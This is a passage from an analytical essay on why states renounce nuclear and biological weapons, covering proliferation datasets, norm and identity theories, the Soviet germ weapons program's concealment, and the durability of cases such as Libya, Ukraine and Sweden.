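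The way datasets divide weapons programs into stages also affects which cases a study includes. In Way's update of the original coding, Sweden explored nuclear weapons but by definition never pursued them, because its cabinet never decided to build a bomb. Libya counts as a pursuer, although its program had made less progress than Sweden's. A study of how states end the pursuit of nuclear weapons would therefore include Libya's decision to stop and leave out Sweden's.

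The dates assigned to programs also matter. Miller considers Iran's place among the states that had an energy program before a weapons program "questionable at best", because Iran had suspended work on its power reactor by the time it started weapons work. Scholars also disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. Dating the start of South Africa's weapons program to 1974 rather than 1978 can change which conditions seem to have caused it.

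Several of these studies share the same coding of which states were seeking weapons. Petrovics uses Singh and Way's work, Miller uses Way's update, and Petrovics describes Mattiacci and Jones as relying on the same data. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested its own model by giving it information from a past year and checking whether it put each country in the right category, treating the Singh and Way categories as the "truth". Its researchers acknowledged that the model was not perfectly calibrated. Because the studies share this coding, a mistake in it could appear in all of their results, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

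### Do the findings predict anything?

In a 2016 article, the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had identified as important causes of proliferation. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight 2023), a reply that mostly agrees with him, describes his methods and results.

Bell first used extreme bounds analysis, which tests whether a variable's effect persists across a very large number of regressions, each with a different combination of other variables. He then used cross-validation, which involves fitting a model to part of the data and using it to predict the rest. Finally, he used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data by different variables and can find combinations that an ordinary regression misses.

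Most of the 31 variables Bell tested did not robustly explain existing patterns of proliferation. Together they predicted new cases little better than an extremely simple model, and no variable did well consistently. Bell added that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect, because it may work indirectly or the researcher may have measured it badly. Many researchers also assume that a cause had the same effect in 1950 as in 2000, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force between those dates.

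Researchers often use the ratio of trade to national income to test whether governments that want access to the world economy avoid nuclear weapons. Solingen and Malnight argue that this ratio can miss a change in what a government wants. For example, South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, adopted an outward-looking economic policy in 1964, when the country still traded very little. They also object that yearly observations of the same country are not independent, since a government that has a nuclear program one year will usually have it the next. Adding more years therefore adds much less information than the number of observations suggests.

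The 31 variables Bell tested do not include Solingen's preferred one, the strength of a ruling coalition that wants economic openness. The tests therefore neither support nor weaken her theory, which rests on comparisons of countries she knows well. These comparisons trace motives better than a regression can, but they do not show whether the theory would predict cases she had not studied.

Bell's results are a reason to be cautious about using any of these estimates as a forecast. For example, the finding that cooperation agreements doubled the rate of rollback does not mean that offering one to a particular government would double the chance that it stops its program. The estimates are more useful for choosing what to look for in the archives. Mattiacci and Jones's result on latency gives historians a reason to check whether officials discussed how quickly they could restart.

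### Biological weapons and superpowers

These datasets cover only nuclear programs, so they leave out Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons. A similar dataset of biological programs would be much less reliable. Researchers would have no equivalent of enrichment plants to count, and in 1980 they would probably have recorded the Soviet Union as having renounced biological weapons, because its violations were still secret.

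The nuclear studies also provide little evidence about the effect of low military utility, the main reason Nixon renounced biological weapons. They cover only one kind of weapon, so researchers can compare states that face larger or smaller threats, but they cannot observe how governments behave when the weapon itself is of little use.

Superpowers are even harder to study this way. A dataset that runs from 1945 to 2012 contains 136 rows for the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), one for each country in each year, and neither government renounced nuclear weapons in any of them. Two histories are far too few to estimate how a superpower's chance of stopping changes with its circumstances. In much of this research, the United States is also the country that offers the rewards and imposes the sanctions. An equation fitted to the whole dataset would still produce a yearly chance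 that the United States gives up its weapons, but that number would be based mostly on governments that depended on a stronger state or feared one.

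## How much do norms, status and reputation move governments?

Statistical studies can record that a government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but not whether its leaders believed in what they signed. Some leaders give up a weapon because they have come to think it wrong, while others still want it but dislike the criticism it brings, and may reverse the decision once the criticism stops. Scholars who study norms have therefore relied more on interviews, speeches and the minutes of private meetings.

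### Three ways to follow a norm

In *Nonproliferation Norms*, the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee uses three terms from social psychology to distinguish kinds of social influence on governments. Persuasion means a government's preferences change, so that it comes to think the weapon is wrong or useless. Social conformity means its preferences stay the same, but it wants the approval of others or fears their disapproval. Identification means it copies a state that matters to it, out of admiration or habit.

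Rublee counts only four states that acquired nuclear weapons in the almost 40 years after the treaty took effect. According to a research memo published by the Stanton Foundation, an American charity, most scholars treat the treaty as a result of this restraint, while Rublee argues that it was also a cause. She applied her three terms to Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany.

Japan could have built a bomb, and neighbouring China tested one in 1964. American records show that Prime Minister Eisaku Sato then privately favoured a Japanese bomb. Yet in 1967 he declared that Japan would not make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them on its territory, and in 1974 he won the Nobel Peace Prize. Sato looks like a case of social conformity, since he publicly upheld a standard he had doubted in private. Much of the Japanese public remembered Hiroshima and opposed the weapons on principle, which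 is closer to persuasion. But the United States had also promised to protect Japan, so it gave up less security than the declaration suggests.

Egypt's restraint is harder to explain by protection. It ratified the NPT in 1981, although Israel, which it had fought in several wars, had nuclear weapons and stayed outside the treaty. However, Egypt also wanted to buy power reactors abroad, and suppliers were more willing to sell to treaty members, so it had a material reason to seek approval.

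The case of Tage Erlander, the Swedish prime minister, is better evidence of persuasion. He kept his change of mind about the bomb from the public, while a politician who only wanted the approval of the bomb's opponents would have told them. But he later said he had been convinced by the danger of making Sweden a target, which fits Rublee's definition of persuasion but does not require a moral norm.

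### How a taboo formed

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Nina Tannenwald (2005) studies how the nuclear taboo arose. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. She defines the nuclear taboo as a prohibition, in practice though not in law, on using nuclear weapons first. She calls it a taboo because people believe the act is forbidden, not simply because nobody has used the weapons since 1945.

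At first there was no taboo against using nuclear weapons. Shortly after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans polled approved of the atomic attacks on Japan. In the 1950s John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons, and in October 1953 the Eisenhower administration formally decided to treat nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions.

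Tannenwald traces the change to four processes, including pressure from citizens and rivalry between states. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, scientists, churches and peace groups publicised the danger of radioactive fallout, and people began to compare nuclear weapons with poison rather than with bigger explosives. The Soviet Union campaigned for a ban partly to discredit the weapons that American strategy relied on. Some 500 million people signed a petition that the communist-led World Peace Council started in 1950.

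Individual leaders mattered too. Harry Truman, who had ordered the attacks on Japan, afterwards refused to let the armed forces keep the bombs, and put them under a civilian commission instead. Each war or crisis that passed without a nuclear attack also made a future attack harder to justify. After the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about this precedent.

Diplomats strengthened the taboo against using nuclear weapons by the way they classified weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. This put even small nuclear weapons in the same category as poison gas, so anyone who wanted to use one had to justify treating it differently.

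The best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from officials who disliked it. In October 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that the government had to "manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". For several years he argued in public that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. By May 1957 he had conceded that world opinion was not ready, and that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war it would look as ruthless as Germany once had. Neither he nor Eisenhower shared the public's feeling. In Rublee's terms they were conforming, and they complained about it in secret meetings, where they had no reason to pretend. Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, who ran the State and Defense Departments in the 1960s, found the use of nuclear weapons almost unthinkable themselves, partly for moral reasons.

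Scott Sagan attributes the nonuse of nuclear weapons to prudence. He prefers to call it a "tradition of nonuse" that rests on practical concerns, including the fear of setting a precedent. Tannenwald answers that leaders talked about nonuse as an obligation and felt bound by it. She accepts that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers reinforced the taboo, but she dates the stalemate to the 1960s, after the taboo had begun to form. That timing is good evidence against the view that the stalemate explains everything, but it does not show that the taboo decided any particular crisis, because American leaders also feared escalation. Tannenwald concedes that chance played a part too, and that the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

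The taboo's main limit in explaining renunciation is that it covers use, not possession. The United States built an immense arsenal while the taboo was forming, and officials reconciled the two by treating the weapons as a deterrent.

### Which leaders want the bomb?

Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, asks why any state has nuclear weapons, since nobody can calculate the costs and benefits of acquiring them. In the second chapter, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, he argues that leaders rely instead on their idea of what the nation stands for and how high it ranks beside the foreign country or group they compare it with.

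A leader may see a rival nation as an enemy with nothing in common, which produces fear, or as a competitor within a community whose rules both accept. The leader may also see their own nation as naturally the rival's equal, which produces pride, or as naturally below it. Hymans calls leaders who accept the lower rank "subaltern".

| Leader's idea of the nation | Fear | Pride | Seeks the bomb | Resists the NPT | Seeks a superpower's protection |
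|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely | Ambiguous to likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Yes | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | No | Yes | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Ambiguous to unlikely |

Fear makes a leader exaggerate the threat and want to act quickly, while pride makes a leader confident that the nation can build the weapon alone and avoid accidents. A leader who feels both hastily decides to build the weapon, with little study of the alternatives. One who is fearful but not proud looks for an ally's protection instead. Pride without fear may lead a leader to refuse to sign the NPT because it divides states into two classes, and outsiders may wrongly conclude that this leader wants a bomb.

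Hymans studied France, Australia, Argentina and India. All four had the technical means, an influential nuclear agency and a stronger regional rival, so explanations based on those conditions predict that each would decide to build a bomb. Only France and India did. Ambition for great-power or regional rank explains the decisions somewhat better, because Hymans codes Australia as lacking it. But it does not explain why Argentina, which had that ambition, never decided to build a weapon.

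India's nuclear tests of 1998 fit Hymans's account of haste. A commentary published by Smith College describes Atal Behari Vajpayee, who became prime minister that March, as an oppositional nationalist. Within weeks he told his aides that "there was no need for much thought" before going ahead. Hymans dates India's decision to 1998 but admits that this is open to question. If India decided in 1974, when Indira Gandhi approved its first nuclear explosion, Vajpayee's beliefs cannot have caused the decision.

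Hymans's theory could also become circular if researchers inferred a leader's idea of the nation from the nuclear decision itself. They have to find it in the leader's earlier statements, which is possible because Hymans holds that leaders form their views before taking office. The review essay *Divining Nuclear Intentions* praised his book and Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* as exceptions in a field that rarely tests its forecasts against research.

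Hymans's theory explains why states start weapons programs better than why they stop them. He thinks a decision to build becomes hard to reverse, because leaders defend their earlier choices and agencies carry on with their work. A later leader who does not want the bomb may be unable to stop the program. In South Africa, F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the program and also found that few people would fight to keep it.

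### Standing with the bomb and standing without it

Charles de Gaulle wrote at the start of his war memoirs that France could not be France without greatness, and he saw the bomb as part of that greatness. Hymans dates France's decision to build the weapon to 1954, when de Gaulle was out of power, so de Gaulle's views explain why he carried the program through after 1958 better than why it began.

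India tried to gain standing both by having the bomb and by showing restraint. For years its leaders had condemned nuclear weapons as immoral. In August 1999, after its nuclear tests, India announced that it would never use the weapons first or against states that had none. According to Tannenwald, it also accused the older nuclear powers of trying to legitimize first use. In 2003 India loosened its promise so that it could respond to a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons.

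Other governments sought status by giving up the weapons. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* quotes South African foreign ministry papers arguing that disarming and joining the NPT would raise national pride by making the country a "respected member" of the international community. A senior Ukrainian official called disarmament "a kind of passport" to the company of civilized nations.

Russia, which also inherited Soviet weapons, kept them. It had less to fear from its neighbours than they had from it, so fear of neighbours cannot explain the difference. Egeland attributes it to status, because Russia took over the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the UN Security Council and its place among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Russian, French and British officials have cited the treaty as proof that their arsenals are legitimate. Ukraine could not claim the same status without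 first overturning the treaty's division between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states.

How much prestige a government loses by disarming also depends on how far it goes. Britain has boasted in documents about how small its arsenal is, because its image as a world power depends on having the bomb and hardly at all on the number of warheads. A British government can therefore cut the arsenal without losing much standing, but could not abolish it so easily. This supports Egeland's view that agreements to reduce stockpiles are a poor guide to what would make a state give up its last weapon.

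### Did the good-citizen identity come first?

Governments that have given up a weapon often describe themselves as good international citizens. If that identity caused the decision, leaders would have held it beforehand. But they may have adopted it afterwards, to explain and take credit for a choice they made for other reasons.

Sweden's identity as an advocate of disarmament grew while its government was putting off a decision on the bomb. At first the country had little reputation for nuclear restraint to protect. From 1962 Alva Myrdal led the Swedish delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, and opinion at home turned firmly against the bomb. By 1968, building one would have contradicted what Swedish diplomats had urged on other governments for years. This identity came too late to explain why Prime Minister Tage Erlander changed his mind in 1957, but it helps explain why later governments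 did not reopen the question.

South Africa could hardly have acted as a good citizen in 1989, when much of the world treated it as an outcast because of apartheid. Its diplomats already wanted other countries to accept it again before the decision to disarm, as the treaty talks of 1988 show. Rublee would class this concern for reputation as social conformity. The good-citizen identity came after the 1994 election, when the African National Congress government presented South Africa as a country that had chosen disarmament, taking credit for a decision the party had not made. In 1995 the government's diplomats helped win agreement to extend the NPT indefinitely.

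When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, there was little sign in the American record that the United States already saw itself as a country that rejected them. His advisers saw public revulsion mainly as a political constraint. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* links the decision to a slowly emerging norm against using disease as a weapon and to criticism of American herbicides in Vietnam, though Nixon kept the herbicides. Reputation became a stronger motive after his announcement, when he also renounced toxins to keep his promise credible.

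### A respectable reason to drop an unwanted weapon?

A skeptic could argue that norms do little more than give governments a respectable reason to drop weapons they no longer want. The history of biological weapons partly supports this view. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a survey of the 44 countries suspected of seeking such weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a program, and most of those had abandoned it by the time they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so signing confirmed a decision they had already made.

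Egeland takes nearly the opposite position and concludes that stigma is a necessary condition for nuclear disarmament. In every case he examines, people had come to see the weapon or practice as shameful before it was abandoned. Studying only successes is a fair way to test whether a condition is necessary. But by the 1980s nuclear weapons carried some stigma almost everywhere, including in the states that kept them, so its presence does little to explain why South Africa disarmed and Britain did not.

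Critics also argue that governments never considered chemical weapons, biological weapons or landmines essential, so their willingness to ban them shows little about nuclear weapons. Egeland grants that this has some merit but replies that the superpowers long defended their chemical and biological stockpiles as necessary for deterrence, and that several countries without nuclear weapons called landmines essential to their security.

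Revulsion can make a weapon less useful, which is the more important reply to the skeptics. A weapon helps an army only if political leaders will authorise its use. If officers doubt that the leaders will, they plan without the weapon and buy substitutes, and after some years it does have little role. Tannenwald describes something like this with tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy's officials paid for stronger conventional forces, blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and fitted electronic locks to prevent unauthorised launches. Later the army and the marines gave up all their nuclear weapons.

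Revulsion can also make a weapon politically harder to acquire. The neutron bomb was a small warhead that produced less blast and more radiation than other nuclear weapons. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann observed that in principle it met the traditional ethical requirements for weapons of war, but protesters feared that it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable, and in 1978 President Carter decided not to produce it. President Reagan ordered production in 1981.

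Revulsion only partly explains the low utility of American germ weapons. It made them a political liability for Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, who wanted to protect the chemical arsenal. But the weapons were also slow to work because victims took time to fall ill, which would have been a drawback even for an army with no moral objections.

Revulsion at a weapon is most likely to lead to renunciation when the weapon has no value as a deterrent. A leader who accepts that a weapon must never be used first may still want it to deter others. Nuclear weapons can serve that purpose, and the horror they inspire may even strengthen the threat. The American nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1967, ten years after Dulles conceded that world opinion would not accept the use of nuclear weapons in local wars. By contrast, Laird thought biological weapons deterred nobody, so once their use was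 unacceptable, he had no reason to keep them. In the 2024 collection that Paxton edited, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue similarly that engineered pandemic pathogens are too transmissible and uncontrollable to be useful for attack or deterrence.

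## Did the renunciations last?

The United States, South Africa, Sweden and Libya have not gone back to the weapons they gave up, although other governments severely tested those decisions. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons program just as the United States was ending its own, and Western governments helped to overthrow Gaddafi less than eight years after he disarmed.

### A treaty without inspectors

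Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research on germ weapons and set up a way to verify the ban. In a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, the historian Milton Leitenberg notes that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions from the final text. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any on-site verification.

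Nixon's negotiators had little reason to insist on verification, since he had already given up biological weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did. If he had made the renunciation conditional on Soviet restraint, they would have needed a way to check it.

Inspection would have been difficult anyway. NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. In the essays Paxton edited, Tristan Volpe puts biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable arms control.

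The convention instead lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. The Council has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. In 2022 Russia asked it to examine American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted the request down.

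### The program that Moscow expanded

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program had stalled. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin and Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics for decades, and Soviet biology had fallen behind. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), some officers thought germ weapons were pointless given the growing nuclear arsenal, and the military command considered ending the program.

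Two men did most to save the Soviet germ weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology and saw that the armed forces could provide it. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's germ weapons work, probably used Ovchinnikov's warning that the Americans would turn genetic engineering into weapons. A secret order set up the new program in 1971, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

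This account relies on interviews and memoirs, because Russia still keeps the decision papers secret. If it is right, scientists looking for funds contributed as much to the expansion as any military plan did.

The Soviet biological weapons program became the largest that any country has run. Besides the military laboratories, a supposedly civilian drug agency called Biopreparat worked at more than forty sites, according to its former deputy chief, Ken Alibek, in *Biohazard*. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* gives a figure of 50,000 staff at 52 facilities. Few of the staff knew the program's full purpose. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was offensive.

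Biopreparat's scientists bred anthrax and plague bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. In a project called Hunter, they tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that an antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus. Leitenberg says none of the engineered agents reached the stockpile, though some were ready by 1990. The armed forces stocked only agents from the older program, which had weaponized anthrax and smallpox, among others. They planned to deliver these agents with cluster bombs and spray tanks on medium-range bombers. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish the intended target, though many of the scientists they interviewed named China.

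### Did Soviet leaders think Nixon was lying?

KGB officers told scientists in secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. As late as 1990, Gorbachev answered American accusations by saying he had heard that the United States had such weapons too.

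American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. From about 1965 they used double agents to mislead Moscow about the US biological program. After Nixon's announcement they also falsely claimed, through the same deception, that the United States was secretly continuing the program. The deception ended in mid-1971, after word of it reached the National Security Council staff. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book.

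But the deception may have had little effect on the Soviet decision. Leitenberg found no mention of it in the Politburo papers available to him, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of it. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had stopped, since they saw the raw reports. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, called his government's signing of the convention pure deception.

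Lower-ranking scientists and officers may well have believed that Nixon's renunciation was a hoax. The claim probably helped those who made the decision argue for it more than it influenced their choice. The claim was also hard to disprove, because the defensive program that Nixon kept could still study "offensive aspects" of germ weapons.

### How the secret came out

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the Biological Weapons Convention. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, found the meat explanation plausible until he led a team to the city in 1992 and showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant.

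The best evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in October 1989. In May 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow privately. Alibek helped to prepare the Soviet denial and took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek defected in 1992.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the Soviet biological weapons program and ordered it closed. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, and inspectors from the three countries visited other sites until 1994. Russian officials then demanded matching access to American laboratories abroad and detailed rules for every visit, and by 1996 the process had ended. The military laboratories remain closed to outsiders,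 and Russia now denies that there was ever an offensive program.

Leitenberg concludes that, without verification, a state can cheat on such a treaty for 18 years. Inspections might have helped, since even the prospect of them affected the Soviet program years before any inspectors arrived. In November 1986, the Politburo was expecting site visits under a future chemical weapons treaty, and it began to set deadlines for destroying the country's germ stockpile and the machines that filled the bombs. But the ministry and Biopreparat kept extending the deadlines, and advanced research went on.

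Governments began negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose defensive work and commercial secrets. That September, American journalists revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials called both projects defensive. They gave other governments reason to doubt that, and the United States had just rejected a protocol for settling such doubts.

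### Why Washington did not start again

The United States did not resume its biological weapons program, even as it gradually learned that the Soviet Union had cheated on a larger scale than expected. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, American intelligence was too limited to prove much. By the time the defector Vladimir Pasechnik supplied the proof, the Soviet Union was weakening, and the American and British governments preferred a quiet settlement to a scandal that might bring Gorbachev down.

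The military reasons for the 1969 decision also still applied. Most germ agents still took days to make anyone ill, and an American arsenal would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, detectors and the nuclear deterrent offered more protection, and the Biological Weapons Convention allowed all three. Restarting would also have meant leaving the convention, which the United States had ratified in 1975, and rebuilding a production plant it had closed. These are inferences from the earlier record, since there is little sign that any president seriously considered a new offensive program.

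The case is only partly reassuring. The United States could ignore Soviet cheating because biological weapons mattered little to the military balance between the two countries and because no war tested that judgement. If genetic engineering had given the Soviet Union a biological weapon that could be aimed precisely and took effect quickly, the unverified treaty would have left the United States badly exposed.

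### What the renouncers kept

Each of the four governments kept something that could help it resume its weapons program. South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs under IAEA inspection and used some of its stock in a research reactor that makes medical isotopes. In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, an American newsroom, reported that about 220 kilograms of weapons-grade material remained, enough for several bombs. President Obama had asked President Jacob Zuma to give it up, and Zuma had refused.

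Sweden kept its nuclear scientists and its power reactors. Many of its defence researchers turned to detecting other countries' nuclear tests with seismometers, work that preserved some of their knowledge and supported disarmament. In 2012 Sweden shipped its last few kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States. The United States kept a defensive biological program that has at times been controversial, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*.

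Mattiacci and Jones found that states with more latency are more likely to stop their weapons programs, which suggests that the capability these states kept helped them stop. It did not lead a later government to restart in any of these cases. Hedging therefore seems to have made the decisions easier without noticeably weakening them, although South Africa has faced no threat since 1989 that would test its restraint.

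Outsiders' reactions depend largely on whether they can see what a state has kept. IAEA inspectors can count South Africa's uranium, so the stockpile has caused diplomatic irritation but little fear. The United States kept some of its germ research secret, so Soviet officials could tell their scientists almost anything about it.

Iran's experience shows that a government can also be attacked for hedging, because the ability to build a weapon can alarm its enemies without deterring them. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a bomb and that its leader had not reversed his 2003 suspension of weapons work. But Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond the needs of a power reactor. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June and went to war with it again in 2026.

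### The lesson of Libya

In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and in October rebels killed him. His son Saif al-Islam, who had helped negotiate the 2003 deal, told Russian television that the lesson for other countries was "you have to be strong". Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment and compared the rewards offered in return to "candy or chocolate" given to a child. In 2016 North Korea's state news agency said that the regimes in Libya and Iraq were destroyed after they gave up their nuclear programs. The Stimson Center collects these statements and concludes that Libya went from a model to a cautionary tale.

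Libya's case is weaker evidence for this lesson than these leaders suggested. Braut-Hegghammer, writing for the Wilson Center, judges that Libya's program was very unlikely ever to succeed, so Gaddafi would probably have had no bomb in 2011 even if he had refused the deal. The mustard gas he still held did not deter NATO. By giving up the program, he mostly lost a chance to bargain for good will again.

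North Korea and Iran cited Libya's fate to defend their nuclear programs, but it did not cause those programs. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell. Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief in 2015, four years after Khamenei's speech criticizing Libya's disarmament. The United States left that agreement in 2018, which gave Iran a more direct reason for distrust.

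Libya's example has made it harder to persuade other states to give up weapons programs. In 2018 John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea, and North Korean officials threatened to cancel a planned summit. They may have been looking for an excuse to cancel, but the comparison also gave them a credible reason to object.

### Ukraine's warheads

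Ukraine is the case governments cite most often against renunciation. How much it gave up depends on who controlled the weapons. After 1991 Ukrainian forces guarded the long-range missiles and Ukraine claimed ownership of the warheads, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Egeland thinks Ukraine could eventually have broken them.

Keeping the weapons in working order would have been harder. Ukraine had a factory that built missiles, but Russian plants made and serviced the warheads. Ukraine had no industry to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and the long-range missiles were designed to reach the United States, not neighboring Russia. Ukraine could perhaps have built a usable arsenal with enough money and several years. But Russia might have attacked in the meantime, and Western governments were threatening to withhold the aid Ukraine needed.

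In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors and other compensation. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to defend it, and American diplomats had carefully used the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees". The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

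Days before that invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that if the memorandum's signatories would not meet to provide security, Ukraine could doubt the whole 1994 bargain. In 2023 Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said he felt terrible about it. Their regret is understandable, but if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it might have become a poor, isolated state with ageing warheads it could not safely maintain, rather than one with a working deterrent.

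Ukraine's experience is still strong evidence that a written assurance from a state that might attack is worth little when circumstances change. The other signatories had promised only to consult and, if nuclear weapons were involved, to go to the Security Council.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Russia's invasion led some Swedish politicians to raise the idea of a national nuclear weapon again, nearly sixty years after parliament had rejected one. In October 2025, Sweden's chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, said of the old program that "there is no plan to restart that right now", explaining that Sweden had joined NATO in 2024 and was covered by the alliance's deterrence (Allen 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*).

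By saying "right now," Claesson allowed for a later change, and his reason would be weaker if NATO's protection looked doubtful. Other European governments had already begun to prepare for that possibility. In March 2025 President Macron offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to allies, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons. In July, France and Britain agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. Most of this discussion has been about sharing the protection of existing arsenals.

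Public debate has gone further in South Korea. Polls regularly find that about 70 per cent or more of South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons. When President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in 2023, the United States responded by giving South Korea more say in nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaties have held up unevenly. More than 190 countries belong to the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But the treaty's members failed to agree on a final text at the 2015 and 2022 review conferences. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, which makes it harder for those two governments to claim they are moving toward disarmament.

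Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still suspect one another of breaking it. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty over whether Russia dismantled all of the biological weapons program it inherited from the Soviet Union. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using artificial intelligence to verify compliance.

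### What went with durability

The United States has kept to its 1969 renunciation of germ weapons even though the Soviet Union cheated, because Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were of little use whatever Moscow did. A government that gives up a weapon it still values in return for another state's restraint is in a much weaker position when that restraint ends.

Whether a renunciation lasted also depended partly on what happened to the people who had built the weapons. Fort Detrick's laboratories took up cancer research, Swedish engineers built commercial reactors, and Armscor turned to other products, which left few people with an interest in restarting the weapons programs. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Ovchinnikov's biologists got their money and institutes by promising weapons, so the program grew after the government had signed a treaty against it.

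Sweden kept its decision not to build nuclear weapons when Russia again became a serious threat, because the government joined NATO for protection instead. Most Swedish politicians in the 1960s would not have accepted such a large break with tradition, but joining addressed the same fear that had once led officers to ask for a bomb.

Libya and Ukraine did not rearm either, but neither could have done so quickly, so their restraint is poor evidence of a durable choice. Their bargains with stronger states failed because neither country got the lasting security its leaders most wanted. Those failures have also made it harder for later negotiators to persuade governments that have watched both cases closely.

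## What income did states give up with these weapons?

The United States, South Africa, Sweden and Libya gave up almost no income with their weapons. No company sold anthrax bombs or nuclear warheads on an open market, and the bans did not cover the profitable technologies closest to each weapon, such as vaccines, power reactors and industrial chemicals. Studies of these cases seldom discuss opportunity cost (the income and other benefits a state loses by not developing a technology), probably because there was so little to lose. Solingen's theory deals instead with the trade and loans a government loses by keeping a weapons program.

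The nearest thing to a market in nuclear weapons was A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which supplied Libya. In the 1960s, however, some engineers expected nuclear explosives to have profitable civilian uses. An American project studied using them to dig harbours and release natural gas, and South Africa's program began as research on mining. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promised non-nuclear members a share of the benefits. The United States ended its project in the 1970s, partly because the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. If the method had worked, governments would have found it much harder to give up the bomb.

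### What the bans left alone

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the later Biological Weapons Convention both allowed medical research to continue. Article X of the convention also requires members to avoid hampering one another's economic development. The modern biotechnology industry did not exist in 1969, since scientists first spliced genes from different organisms in the early 1970s. Nobody proposed banning the underlying science, a step that would have cost the United States an industry that now sells insulin and cancer drugs.

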